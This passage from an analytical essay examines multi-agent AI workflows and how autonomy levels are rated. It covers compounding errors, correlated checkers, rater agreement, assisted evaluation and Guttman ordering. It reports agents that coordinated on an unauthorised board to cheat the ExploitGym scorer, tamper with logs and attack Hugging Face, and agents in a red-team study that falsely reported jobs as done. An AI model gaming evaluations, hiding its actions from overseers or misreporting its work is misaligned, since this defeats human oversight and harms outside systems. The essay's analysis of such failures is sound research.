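Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives a general form of this trade-off for agents that revise their answers after a discussion. If a wrong answer becomes right with probability *a* and a right answer becomes wrong with probability *b*, another round helps only while accuracy is below

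*p*\* = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

For the checker that repairs half the errors and spoils 3% of the correct results, *p*\* is 0.5 / 0.53, or about 94%, just below the 95% the agents started at. The better the agents already are, the fewer errors there are to repair and the more correct results there are to spoil. This could explain why debate hurt in Choi and colleagues' study and why Kim and colleagues found less benefit for stronger single agents. The formula treats *a* and *b* as fixed, but a real agent is probably more likely to change its answer when several others disagree with it.

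Errors are rarely independent in practice. If the same difficult invoices cause errors at many steps, fewer invoices fail overall. At one extreme, the same 5% of invoices fail at all ten steps and the other 95% go through. At the other extreme, no invoice fails at more than one step, and half the invoices fail. The share that goes through can therefore be anywhere from 50% to 95%, and the 60% figure applies only if errors are independent.

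Errors that an agent shares with its checker can only make the chain less reliable. Suppose both run on the same model and a smudged 7 on the invoice looks like a 1. If the reading agent enters 1, the checker is likely to misread the digit too and approve the entry. Because the two have the same weaknesses, a checker that finds half of all mistakes in a general test may find only a tenth of those this agent makes. The chain then succeeds 63% of the time, barely more than with no checker, although the company pays for ten more model calls per invoice. Voting has the same problem. Three agents that are each right 95% of the time produce a correct majority 99.3% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 95% of the time if they all make the same errors.

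A critic that checks another agent's work can contribute little. Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of planner, executor and critic in *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*. They ran all three roles on one small model and automatically improved the team's instructions, using the same total number of model calls for this as for the single agent. On 134 household tasks in a text simulation, the team succeeded 76.9% of the time and the single agent 75.4%, a difference that could easily be chance. The team made 1.8 times as many calls per task. The critic intervened 163 times and never changed the executor's decision. However, the automatic process had left the critic with no specific instructions, and a larger model might fill the role better. The experiment also didn't measure how often the critic and the executor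 would have made the same mistake.

Using a different model for the checker should make shared errors less common, but it doesn't guarantee better work. Kim and colleagues tested 13 teams of mixed models on the website tasks. Mixed teams with an orchestrator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the strong model. Mixed peer teams scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger members. For an invoice, ordinary code that adds up the lines and compares the total with the order may be a better checker than a second model, because it doesn't share the first model's weaknesses.

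### Failures that belong to the group

A workflow can fail even when each agent does its own task correctly, because information can get lost between agents. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues examined 150 records of multi-agent systems at work and identified 14 types of failure, which they sorted into three groups: poor specification of the system or its task, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result.

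The raters agreed closely on which failures a record contained. Kim and colleagues give a Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, of 0.88 out of 1. This is good evidence that people can consistently identify how a team failed, which is a different task from assigning it a level. The agreement doesn't show that teams fail more often than single agents, because the sample contained only teams. Single agents can also have some of the failures in the taxonomy, such as misunderstanding the task or stopping before checking the result.

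*Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 study, looked for failures in a less controlled setting. The agents shared a chat server and had lasting memory, and twenty researchers spent two weeks using them and trying to make them misbehave. Some failures involved one agent, such as obeying a stranger or reporting a job as done when it wasn't. Others needed at least two. Unsafe practices passed from one agent to another, and two agents instructed to relay each other's messages kept up a conversation for more than a week that would have ended if either had stopped. The researchers selected these cases to show what can go wrong, so the cases don't indicate how often such failures happen.

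The agents' L2 rating on Mirsky's scale applies to each agent separately, so it doesn't cover how one agent responds when another keeps writing.

Between 7 and 13 July 2026, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI communicated on an unauthorised message board while working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it away from the others and from outside systems. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked on the whole test. They then spent days working together to make the scoring program accept it, and tried to tamper with the logs. This account comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises an investigation by METR, an evaluation organisation, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

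They also used the board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face. METR estimated that about 700 of them took part. According to beSpacific's copy of the report (2026), two METR staff members and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI, so the account relies on a short inspection of a very large number of records.

CooperBench's agents were assigned to share work and did worse together than alone. OpenAI's agents had no such assignment but still organised a project that lasted several days. The board may have made this easier, because each agent could use what others had posted without first agreeing on a plan with them, and a discovery remained available after the agent that made it had finished. An assessor who examined one agent before the incident would have found a program in a sandbox with a single test to complete. The agent's level of agency would not have reflected the number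 of agents on the board or the methods already posted there, although these largely determined what the agent could do.

The agents didn't all behave alike. According to a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion of the investigation, one agent recognised another's activity as malicious and refused to take part. An assessor who tested only that agent would have been reassured, while hundreds of others continued the attack.

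## How a system is given its level, and whether raters agree

An assessor can work out a system's level from its documentation, its code, its developers' opinions or its behaviour in a test. These sources don't always match. The invoice system's manual might state that a manager reviews every payment above €10,000, while the logs show that the manager approves each one within two seconds.

### Levels from documentation

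*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses public information to describe 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. It covers 45 fields for each agent, including its autonomy level on Feng and colleagues' scale, where the user is an operator at L1 and an observer at L5. The annotators read manuals, websites and policies, watched demonstrations and sometimes opened accounts to look at products, but they didn't test how the agents behaved.

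| Kind of agent | Number | Typical levels | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | L1–L3 | Claude Code, L1–L4 |
| Browser | 5 | L4–L5 | Perplexity Comet, L4–L5 |
| Enterprise | 13 | L1–L2 in design, L3–L5 in use | HubSpot Breeze, L1–L3 in design, L5 in use |

The levels are ranges partly because one product can offer several modes. Claude Code is much like a simple chatbot when it only makes plans, but in auto-approve mode it can take many steps without asking. A rating of L1–L4 rules out only one of the five levels, so a company can learn little from it about how closely to supervise the agent.

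The AI Agent Index website describes enterprise agents as moving from L1–L2 during design to L3–L5 once deployed. This can happen without any improvement in the software. An accounts manager who builds an invoice workflow chooses its triggers, actions and limits, perhaps with suggestions from a model. Once the workflow is live, an incoming email can start it and nobody needs to be involved. A company could truthfully report such an agent as L1 or L5, depending on which stage it meant.

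An agent's autonomy also depends on its settings. HubSpot's Breeze asks for approval by default, but customers can build background workflows that run without approval. Staufer and colleagues rated the most capable version that a customer could readily set up, so a Breeze agent with the default settings may have less autonomy than its L5 rating suggests.

Seven of the paper's authors did the annotation, including Feng, who had helped to devise the levels. Each was responsible for certain fields across all 30 agents, so one person, or very few, probably set the levels. This should make the levels consistent with each other, but it doesn't show that anyone else would have chosen the same ones. A second annotator reviewed every entry, and the team discussed discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350 fields. That is under 3%, but many fields record simple facts, such as the developer's name or the price,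 and the 37 could include all 30 levels or none of them.

Staufer and colleagues report no figure for how well raters agreed on the levels. Such a figure would be hard to interpret under their procedure, because a reviewer who has already seen a rating isn't judging independently. They also screened the entries with GPT-5.2 and invited the companies to correct them. They hoped for 30 replies but received only four with substantive comments.

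### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa compares how often two raters agree with how often they would agree by chance:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases in which the raters agreed, and *p*ₑ is the share in which chance alone would make them agree. Suppose two assessors independently rate the same 100 workflows. Each puts 10 at level 1, 20 at level 2, 40 at level 3 and 30 at level 4, and they agree on 70 of the workflows. If they had handed out those levels at random, they would both have chosen level 1 for 1% of the workflows (0.1 × 0.1), level 2 for 4%, level 3 for 16% and level 4 for 9%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.30, and

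*κ* = (0.70 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.57

The assessors' kappa was 0.57, meaning they achieved 57% of the agreement possible beyond chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse than chance.

Correcting for chance agreement can greatly change how well raters appear to agree. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three people used the same rubric to mark where someone should have intervened in an agent's work. Two of them agreed on 35 of the 56 actions (63%), but all 35 were actions that neither had marked, and their kappa was −0.18. The other two pairs had kappas of 0.35 and 0.09. Mirsky's L3 requires an agent to recognise when it should hand back control, so assessors who disagree about when that is will struggle to agree on whether an agent has reached L3.

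Ordinary kappa counts a disagreement between levels 2 and 3 as heavily as one between levels 1 and 5, while weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. Fleiss' kappa handles more than two raters. Cohen's kappa requires the same two raters for every item, and *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues that almost no evaluation of agents meets this condition.

Raters can also disagree with themselves. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports that when annotators were given the same questions twice, they gave the same score 82% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.69. These figures are rough because only five questions were repeated. Still, two raters are unlikely to agree with each other much more than each agrees with their own earlier scores.

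### Levels from code

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025), Cihon, Stein and colleagues rated systems without running them, which costs little and avoids any damage an agent might do during a test. They chose ten applications that use AutoGen, an open-source framework for building multi-agent systems. Three researchers read the code and rated five properties of each application as lower, middle or higher autonomy.

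| Property | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | Agents interact in a fixed order | Agents can interact without limit | 0.67 |
| Human involvement | Agents always consult the user | Agents never consult the user | 0.65 |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | Access to the internet and the local machine | 0.60 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 0.47 |
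| Actions | Conversation only | Any action that code can perform | 0.30 |

Across all five properties, kappa was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues call substantial agreement. Kappa was much lower for actions than for orchestration, but the raters may have agreed about equally often on both. Eight of the ten applications have the highest final rating for actions, and raters who chose "higher" that often would usually agree by chance. The orchestration ratings are more spread out. If the individual raters used the levels in the same proportions as the final results, they agreed about 78% of the time on actions and 80% on orchestration. A sample with more variety in what the agents can do would better test the actions rating.

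The raters looked for particular settings in the code. In AutoGen, `human_input_mode` determines whether an agent asks for a person's input after every step, only when it is about to stop, or never. The published guide gives an application a middle rating if its agents have a mixture of these settings. Dream Team and GraphRAG_Ollama each have one agent that involves a person and others that work without one, so both seem to belong in the middle. But the raters' consensus put Dream Team at the "never consults" end and GraphRAG_Ollama at the "always consults" end. They may have had good reasons, since the person is a fallback in some designs and the main source of input in others, but the guide doesn't mention this distinction.

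The invoice system would cause a similar problem. Its approval rule is in the payment tool, so all five agents could be set to "never", and an inspector would have to read the tool's code to find out that a manager approves large payments. Cihon and colleagues had the same difficulty with actions, which developers can add through custom tools or other frameworks. They also ask whether an agent that needs approval after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click. Both agents consult the user, and the setting alone doesn't distinguish them.

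### Ratings by the people who built the system

Developers know things about a system that aren't in its manual or code. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a small language model whose developers relied heavily on AI agents to build it. Nine core contributors rated how autonomously the agents worked on 11 kinds of task, from cleaning data to deploying the model.

On their rubric, AI at L1 helps with single steps. At L2 it runs workflows that people have defined, and at L3 it adapts routine workflows but needs approval for consequential decisions. At L4 it plans, carries out and revises the work within objectives that people set. At L5 it also chooses the research objectives. The rubric defines each level for each task. In data cleaning, for example, AI at L3 proposes a new way to filter the data and asks before making a major change, while at L4 it develops its own quality criteria and checks them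 against the model's later performance.

| Task | Nine ratings | Team's final level |
|---|---|---|
| Experimentation and monitoring | One L3, seven L4, one L5 | L4 |
| Model evaluation | One L1, one L3, seven L4 | L3 |
| Data acquisition | One L1, two L2, six L4 | L3 |
| Model architecture design | Two L1, six L2, one L3 | L2 |

The report on the model includes all 99 ratings, and the Fleiss' kappa calculated from them is about 0.31. Pairs of contributors gave a task the same level 53% of the time, compared with 31% expected by chance, and 88% of the pairs of ratings differed by at most one level. But L3 and L4 differ in whether a person approves consequential decisions, so a one-level disagreement could matter a great deal to whoever supervises the agents.

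The contributors may have been rating different things. The one who rated model evaluation L1 may have done most of that work by hand while seven colleagues left it to agents. In that case, the low kappa would reflect different working habits more than a vague rubric. Giving all nine raters the same recordings of agents at work would help separate the two explanations.

The team settled on the final levels by consensus, and these did not always match the majority's choice. Seven of nine contributors chose L4 for both experimentation and model evaluation, but the team gave experimentation L4 and model evaluation L3. In all, four tasks have a final level of L3 although most contributors chose L4. The final levels alone don't show how divided the contributors were, or that the majority often rated the agents higher. The team describes the ratings as contributors' judgements, not standardised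 measurements.

*Agents of Chaos* also rates agents that its own researchers set up, saying cautiously that the agents "appear to operate at" Mirsky's L2. A developer who rates its own product against competitors has more reason to be generous.

Presgraves's Autonomous Agency Scale involves this kind of comparison. Its seven dimensions cover how far a system thinks unprompted, keeps its memory and identity over time, responds to its surroundings, deals with people, makes creative work, understands itself and sets its own goals. Presgraves rated six systems from 0 to 5 on each dimension, once for when a user is engaging with the system and once for when it is idle. The table shows the averages.

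| System | While engaged | While idle |
|---|---|---|
| Airi | 3.71 | 3.86 |
| Hermes Agent | 2.43 | 1.86 |
| Manus | 2.43 | 0.71 |
| Claude Code | 2.29 | 0.57 |
| Siri | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT | 1.57 | 0.86 |

Presgraves developed Airi, a companion system, and had interacted with it for about eleven months, but rated the other five systems mainly from public documentation. Even an impartial rater might have found more evidence of autonomy in the system they knew best.

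Airi's idle score also depends on whether its activity counts as merely scheduled, which is debatable. A timer wakes the system periodically, and the scale gives merely scheduled activity no more than a 2. Presgraves argues that the timer only supplies computing time, while Airi's internal state determines what it does, but accepts that a rater who rejected this argument would cap the affected scores at 2. Capping all six of Airi's idle scores of 4 would lower its average from 3.86 to 2.14, not far above Hermes Agent's.

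Presgraves acknowledges these weaknesses and doesn't claim that the scale is fully validated. Each assessment gives the wording of the test that the system passed and the reason it didn't get the next level, so another rater could challenge individual scores. Nobody has yet measured whether independent raters would agree.

### High agreement on a different question

Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, report a kappa of 0.94, far higher than the figures for code inspection or ZGCM-1, but they were coding developers' preferences rather than rating systems. They asked 448 developers at Microsoft where they wanted AI to play the biggest role in their work and what they didn't want it to handle. They then split the written answers into 1,535 responses about particular tasks and coded the most autonomy each developer would accept.

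An explicit rule assigned each response a level by checking for certain kinds of wording in a fixed order and stopping at the first match. A response was L1 if the developer refused all AI involvement in a task, L2 if they wanted only suggestions, L3 if AI could act but needed approval first, L4 if AI could act unless the developer vetoed the action, and L5 if AI could act with almost no human involvement. The rule allowed an intermediate label when the wording fell between two levels, which happened in about 8% of responses.

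Three language models from different companies applied the rule separately, and the majority label was used. To check the results, two researchers independently coded the answers of 67 participants. The weighted kappa between the two researchers was 0.94. Each researcher's agreement with the models was about as high, at 0.95 and 0.92.

Several things probably contributed to such close agreement. The responses were short, and the rule specified which words to look for. One of the two researchers had helped develop the rule, though the other had not. The weighting also penalises disagreements by the square of the distance between levels, so a one-level disagreement counts only lightly. Someone rating a working system, by contrast, has to decide which evidence to look at before applying any rule.

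Of the developers' responses, 74% were at L3 or below, and developers accepted less autonomy for mentoring and design than for testing. These responses show how much autonomy developers would permit, not the level of any actual agent. That permission depends partly on how developers feel about the work. Choudhuri and colleagues found that developers who identified strongly with a task would accept less autonomy for it, and inspecting the agent could not reveal how strongly a developer identifies with a task.

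The study suggests that people can apply a five-level scale consistently when the rule is specific enough. A comparable test for systems would give two assessors the same manual, code and logs for about 50 multi-agent workflows. It would also give them rules for which agent's user to consider and what to do when the evidence conflicts.

### A test with a helper standing by

Feng and colleagues consider code inspection a reasonable first check, but it doesn't show how an agent and its user interact. They propose an "assisted evaluation", which works as follows:

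1. Choose a set of tasks and a pass mark, *T*.
2. Run the agent without any help. If it reaches *T* on all the main tasks, it is at L5.
3. If not, repeat the tasks with a helper who can approve or reject actions, as a user does at L4.
4. If the agent still falls short, let the helper give advice (L3), then share the work (L2), and finally direct it (L1).
5. Stop when the agent reaches *T*, and assign a level from the helper's record of what they did.

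The helper can be a person or another agent. Suppose three invoice agents each prepare 100 invoices and the pass mark is 90. The table gives invented scores for the first three rounds, although a tester would normally stop testing an agent once it passed.

| Help available | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (L5) | 70 | 92 | 91 |
| Approval (L4) | 82 | 94 | 86 |
| Advice (L3) | 91 | 96 | 93 |
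| Level | L3 | L5 | L5 |

If B is the same software as A with a better model, the two have the same design, including the same buttons and the same rules for when to ask. A scale that grades design should put them at the same level. The test puts them two levels apart because B needs less help, so it partly measures capability, which the scale was supposed to keep separate.

The pass mark also affects the result. A would rise to L4 if the mark were 80, and B would fall to L3 if it were 95. Chance affects the result too, because an agent that gets 91 of 100 invoices right could have a true success rate from about 84% to 95%.

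*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) explicitly treats autonomy as a "capability boundary". Its test allows no help and makes the tasks harder until the agent's success rate drops below a threshold. The agent's autonomy level is the hardest task level it passed. Feng and colleagues' test instead keeps the tasks the same and increases the help. The results of both tests depend on how good the agent is at the work.

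Design can still influence the result of the assisted evaluation, and Feng and colleagues don't resolve this. They want to measure the involvement an agent *requests*, but their procedure finds the least involvement it *needs*. Suppose B's developers make it ask for approval before every payment. In the first round, nobody answers. If B waits, it fails and gets a lower level because of its design. If the tester lets it continue, it scores 92 and gets L5, although the product always asks for approval. It would be clearer to report both how much involvement the product asks for and how well it works with that much.

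*Trust Before Autonomy* (2026) separates the two in this way for agents that analyse satellite images in a crisis. It treats the user's role as a design choice but lists the evidence that each role requires. For example, an agent that drafts flood maps for an analyst to edit must come with figures for its accuracy and a map of its uncertainty. The paper finds that no agent has formally passed even the first test it sets, because no benchmark reports both how consistently an agent succeeds over repeated attempts and whether it declines questions it can't answer.

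In a multi-agent workflow, an agent's level would also depend on who helps it. The matching agent's user is the orchestrator, which could therefore act as its helper. A strong orchestrator might get it to the pass mark with a few words of advice, while a weak one might have to do half the work itself. The matching agent would be at L3 with the strong orchestrator and L2 with the weak one, with no change to its own model or design.

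Running all five rounds takes a lot of resources, so Feng and colleagues suggest that testers could start at the level they expect and adjust the help from there. This shortcut works only if more help never makes the result worse. Agent C gets L5 if the tester starts without help. But a tester who starts at L3 sees it pass with 93, reduces the help, sees it fail with 86 and settles on L3. Feng and colleagues accept that a user's involvement can make some results worse.

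Nobody appears to have published results from an assisted evaluation. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) uses a related method, in which a language model reads a record of a real workflow and rates how much the user had to steer the agent. Questions that only the user could answer don't lower the score, but corrections and repeated instructions do. The score applies to a single run, so the same agent might score high on a routine invoice and low on a confusing one. The score also falls when the agent fails to finish, which again mixes autonomy with capability.

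Records of use can also show whether a person's approval is a real check. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends checking how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject what an agent proposes. It also suggests inserting proposals that contain a serious mistake, with the action blocked so that it can't do harm. If the manager approves a payment to the wrong supplier in such a test, the invoice system has more autonomy in practice than its approval rule implies.

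## Whether the levels come in a fixed order

Even if every assessor puts a system at level 4, a buyer may not know whether it can do what levels 1 to 3 require. Only some scales define their levels so that, as on a ladder, reaching one means passing all the lower ones. On DeepMind's performance scale, Expert means doing a task better than 90% of skilled adults and Competent means doing it better than 50% of them, so any system that reaches Expert also meets the standard for Competent. But OpenAI's definitions don't guarantee that a system that aids in invention can also prepare a payment.

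### How to test the order

In the 1940s the sociologist Louis Guttman developed a method that researchers can use to check whether levels come in a fixed order. They choose one pass-or-fail test for each level and give all the tests to a range of systems. If the levels form a perfect Guttman scale, every system passes all the tests up to some point and fails all the tests after it. The number of passes then shows which tests a system passed, so a system with three passes must have passed tests 1, 2 and 3.

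The table below applies this to a ladder for accounts work, modelled on OpenAI's five levels. The five tests are explaining an invoice to a clerk (talk), working out the tax on a difficult invoice (reason), preparing a payment in the accounting system (act), devising a better fraud check than the company's current one (invent), and running the accounts department for a month (organise). The systems and results are hypothetical.

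| System | Talk | Reason | Act | Invent | Organise | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple chatbot | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | 0 |
| Better chatbot | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | 0 |
| Invoice agent | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | 0 |
| Research model | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | 2 |
| Payment program | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail | 2 |
| Complete system | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | 0 |

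An error is a result that differs from the pattern expected for a system with that many passes. The research model has three passes, so it should have passed "act" and failed "invent", but it did the opposite. The payment program has one pass, which should have been "talk". That makes four errors in 30 results, and

reproducibility = 1 − errors / all results = 1 − 4/30 = 0.87

Researchers customarily want at least 0.90, so this ladder narrowly fails.

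The figure depends on how the researcher counts errors. Another common rule is to count the fewest results that would have to change to put a row in order. The research model then has only one error, because changing its "act" result to a pass would put its row in order. The payment program also has one. Reproducibility rises to 0.93, which is enough for the same ladder to pass.

The figure also depends on which systems are included. Six more simple chatbots would add 30 results and no errors, which would also raise it to 0.93 under the original rule. Some of the apparent success doesn't depend on the order. Guessing the more common result for each test would get 21 of the original 30 right. Using the order gets 26 right, which cuts the errors from nine to four, a reduction of 0.56 as a proportion. Measuring the improvement over guessing in this way is much like kappa's correction for chance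 agreement.

### What the published scales allow

It is hard to find a Guttman test of an AI agent scale, although one may exist under another name. For example, a researcher might have used Mokken scaling, a related method that treats the order as a tendency instead of a strict rule.

Naik and colleagues have data in roughly the right form to test the order, because their three judges rated many capabilities separately in up to 30 code repositories. But the published figures cover how well the judges agreed, not whether agents gained the capabilities in a consistent order. Some of the capabilities are gates, which require a minimum rating. The judges found no agent below the minimum at two gates, which concern whether the agent's purpose is documented and whether its tools have clear interfaces. A test that every system passes can't produce an error at the bottom of a ladder, so it raises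 reproducibility without testing the order.

The Autonomous Agency Scale has a written test for each level, but its published ratings can't show whether the levels come in a fixed order either. Presgraves gave each system the highest level whose test it met, which doesn't require checking the lower levels. Assuming that each system also passed the lower tests would give a reproducibility of 1.00 whatever the systems could do.

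Some of the tests exclude each other. At level 1 for self-awareness, a system "possesses no internal model of its capabilities or identity", while at level 3 it models its current state accurately. Because these levels are categories, like age groups, a researcher would have to rewrite them as cumulative abilities before testing their order.

Feng and colleagues' scale needs a different kind of test because its higher levels give the user fewer controls. One possible test is whether an agent that succeeds with little help also succeeds with more. In the invented results for the assisted evaluation, Agent C breaks that order by passing alone but failing with a helper who can only approve or reject its actions.

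### OpenAI's levels and the mathematics of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in mathematics, produced by an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model solved 63% of these problems in full and special cases of another 27%. About a fifth of the results are counterexamples, and most of the rest are general proofs. For 42% of them, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), one contained a sign error and the other two relied on the construction that the error invalidated.

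If new mathematics counts as innovation, the model meets both reported wordings of level 4, and it did so without a large team of agents. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues conclude that this rules out the swarms of 10,000 agents used before. Under Hugging Face's manual, an invoice system would still rank higher than the model if one of the system's agents could start another.

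OpenAI's agents did less well on ordinary work. In the same month, they completed only 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI seems to have reached level 4 before completing level 3.

These results don't establish a Guttman error, which requires one system to pass a higher test and fail a lower one. The agents may not have run on the model that wrote the proofs. It is also easy to judge the two results by different standards. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and it produced results on roughly 9% of them. OpenAI passes both levels if one success is enough to show that a system "can" do something, and fails both if a system must succeed at least half the time. The results contradict the fixed order only if the assessor sets a lower standard for invention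 than for action.

There is good reason to judge research by its best results and office work by its reliability. A new theorem is valuable even after ten failed attempts at other problems, because the failures can be discarded. When an agent fails at half its office tasks, someone has to find out which half. OpenAI's one-line definitions don't specify which standard applies.

The definitions themselves allow clearer exceptions. AlphaFold helps researchers design drugs, so it aids in invention, but it can't hold a conversation. OpenAI could reasonably reply that it meant the levels only for general-purpose systems, but even a general-purpose system might do all the work of a bookkeeping firm, and so reach level 5, without ever inventing anything.

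### Order of arrival

A more modest defence is that the levels mark the order in which abilities usually arrive. A system at level 4 could then lack a level 3 ability without refuting the scale. This fits the scale's original purpose of tracking progress, and Presgraves calls the scale a "roadmap". Osmani defends the ladder for coding agents similarly.

So far, OpenAI's products have arrived in roughly the order of the levels. ChatGPT came out in 2022 and the company's first reasoning model in 2024. Operator, an agent that uses a web browser for its user, followed in January 2025, well before the mathematics manuscripts.

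This record is weaker evidence for a fixed order than it looks. When OpenAI presented the levels in July 2024, chatbots already existed and executives thought level 2 was close, so only the order of levels 3, 4 and 5 was a real forecast. A random guess at that order would have a one-in-six chance of being right, and an informed guess would have better odds, since few people would have expected AI to run an organisation first. Better evidence would come from recording when systems from several developers first passed the same five tests, one for each level. If a company that concentrated on mathematics reached level 4 ("invent") before level 3 ("act"), the order would reflect OpenAI's priorities more than anything about AI.

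Whether the defence is good enough depends on how the levels are used. An investor who wants to know what is likely to come next may need only a typical order. An accounts manager about to give a system access to the bank needs to know what that system can do, and a "level 4" rating would not guarantee that it can do level 3 work.

### Why averages mislead

Even a scale with a fixed order can give misleading averages, because any increasing numbers would record the order equally well. Presgraves could have labelled the levels 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 instead of 0 to 5, so that each step after level 1 doubles the score. The table applies these alternative labels to two of the systems while a user is engaging with them.

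| Dimension | Claude Code, level | Claude Code, recoded | Siri, level | Siri, recoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive autonomy | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Temporal persistence | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Environmental agency | 4 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Social agency | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Creative agency | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-awareness | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Goal formation | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 2.29 | 3.14 | 1.71 | 1.86 |

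Claude Code's lead over Siri grows from 0.57 to 1.29, although neither system has changed. Its average was a third higher than Siri's and is now 69% higher. Without evidence about the size of the steps between levels, there is no basis for choosing one figure over the other as the true gap.

Claude Code's average stays above Siri's under any recoding that keeps the levels in order. Sorted from highest to lowest, Claude Code's levels are 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and Siri's are 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, so Claude Code's level is at least as high at every position. Unequal weights could reverse the ranking. Siri has the higher level for temporal persistence, which covers memory and identity over time, and with the original numbers its average would be higher if that dimension counted more than five times as much as each of the others.

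Other rankings can change when the levels are recoded. Suppose one invoice system is at level 2 for reading, matching and fraud detection, while another is at levels 4, 1 and 0. The first has the higher average with the ordinary numbers (2.00 to 1.67), but the second has the higher average after recoding (3.00 to 2.00).

Averages are especially risky in a multi-agent workflow. If four agents are at level 1 on Feng and colleagues' scale and the payment agent is at level 5, the average is 1.8. That sounds like close supervision, even though the payment agent, the only one that can send money, is unsupervised.

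Some summaries avoid the problem because they use only the order of the levels. One such summary is the median, but it is 2 for both Claude Code and Siri, so it hides the difference between them. Counting the dimensions at level 3 or above shows more of that difference, since Claude Code has three and Siri has one.

### Uneven abilities

Researchers call AI systems "jagged" when they are much better at some tasks than at others. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner traces the word to a study that Ethan Mollick co-wrote. One of Toner's examples is an agent that ran a small shop for Anthropic's employees. It sometimes gave customers a made-up payment address, so it couldn't receive their money, and it sold metal objects at a loss because it hadn't looked up what they cost. It also told a customer that it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blazer and a red tie. Running a shop is a small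 version of the work of an organisation, yet the agent failed at tasks that a new shop assistant could do.

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, point out that models can match experts at many difficult tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. They argue that developers should measure this unevenness instead of averaging it away, and propose profiles and metrics to describe it.

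AI abilities can be jagged and still follow a fixed order, because tasks might have an order of difficulty for AI that differs from the human one but is the same for every system. If every model were better at proving theorems than at preparing payments, putting "invent" below "act" could produce a perfect Guttman scale. No single order fits if the order of difficulty differs between systems. In the hypothetical table, swapping those two levels would remove the research model's errors but give the invoice agent two errors, so the total would still be four.

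### Whether a test measures what it names

A faulty test can also make a system appear to break the order. The research model might have failed "act" because the accounting system's login page didn't load. That failure wouldn't show whether the model can prepare a payment.

A Guttman test can show that a set of tests forms a scale, but not what the scale measures. Suppose a developer writes five tests of "autonomy" and happens to use a longer invoice in each one. Systems that can handle more text will pass more of the tests, in perfect order, and reproducibility will be 1.00, even though the tests measure how much text a system can handle rather than its autonomy.

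OpenAI's agents nearly produced a score of this kind by cheating on ExploitGym. A high score would have reflected their skill at fooling the scoring program more than their skill at the test's exercises, though fooling the program presumably took some hacking skill too.

The choice of tasks can matter as much as the scoring. Leech and colleagues contrast the model's results on 372 of 4,000 problems with a 45% success rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement. Harder problems could explain the drop even if the model had improved, so neither rate measures mathematical ability as a whole.

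A developer can check a benchmark by changing something that shouldn't matter. If every fake invoice in a fraud test uses the same unusual font, the developer can replace the font and run the test again. A system whose score collapses was recognising the font. The developer can also compare benchmarks, since two fraud tests should rank systems more alike than a fraud test and a reading test do. A company that pays invoices would benefit most from checking whether systems with higher fraud scores let fewer false invoices through in actual use.

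## What research on older automation levels found

Engineers numbered levels of automation decades before AI agents existed, first for undersea robots and later for aircraft, control rooms and cars. Many agent scales borrow from these older ones. Researchers have also tested whether a machine's level on the older scales predicts how well its human operator performs, but such tests are rare for agent scales.

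### From undersea robots to cars

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Their ten levels describe how an operator and a computer can share a decision.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, until a person has decided what to do |
| 2–4 | Lists the options, suggests one, or selects one that the person may still decline |
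| 5 | Acts if the person approves |
| 6 | Announces its choice in time for the person to stop it |
| 7–9 | Acts, then reports to the person always, on request, or when it sees fit |
| 10 | Decides whether to act and whether to tell anyone |

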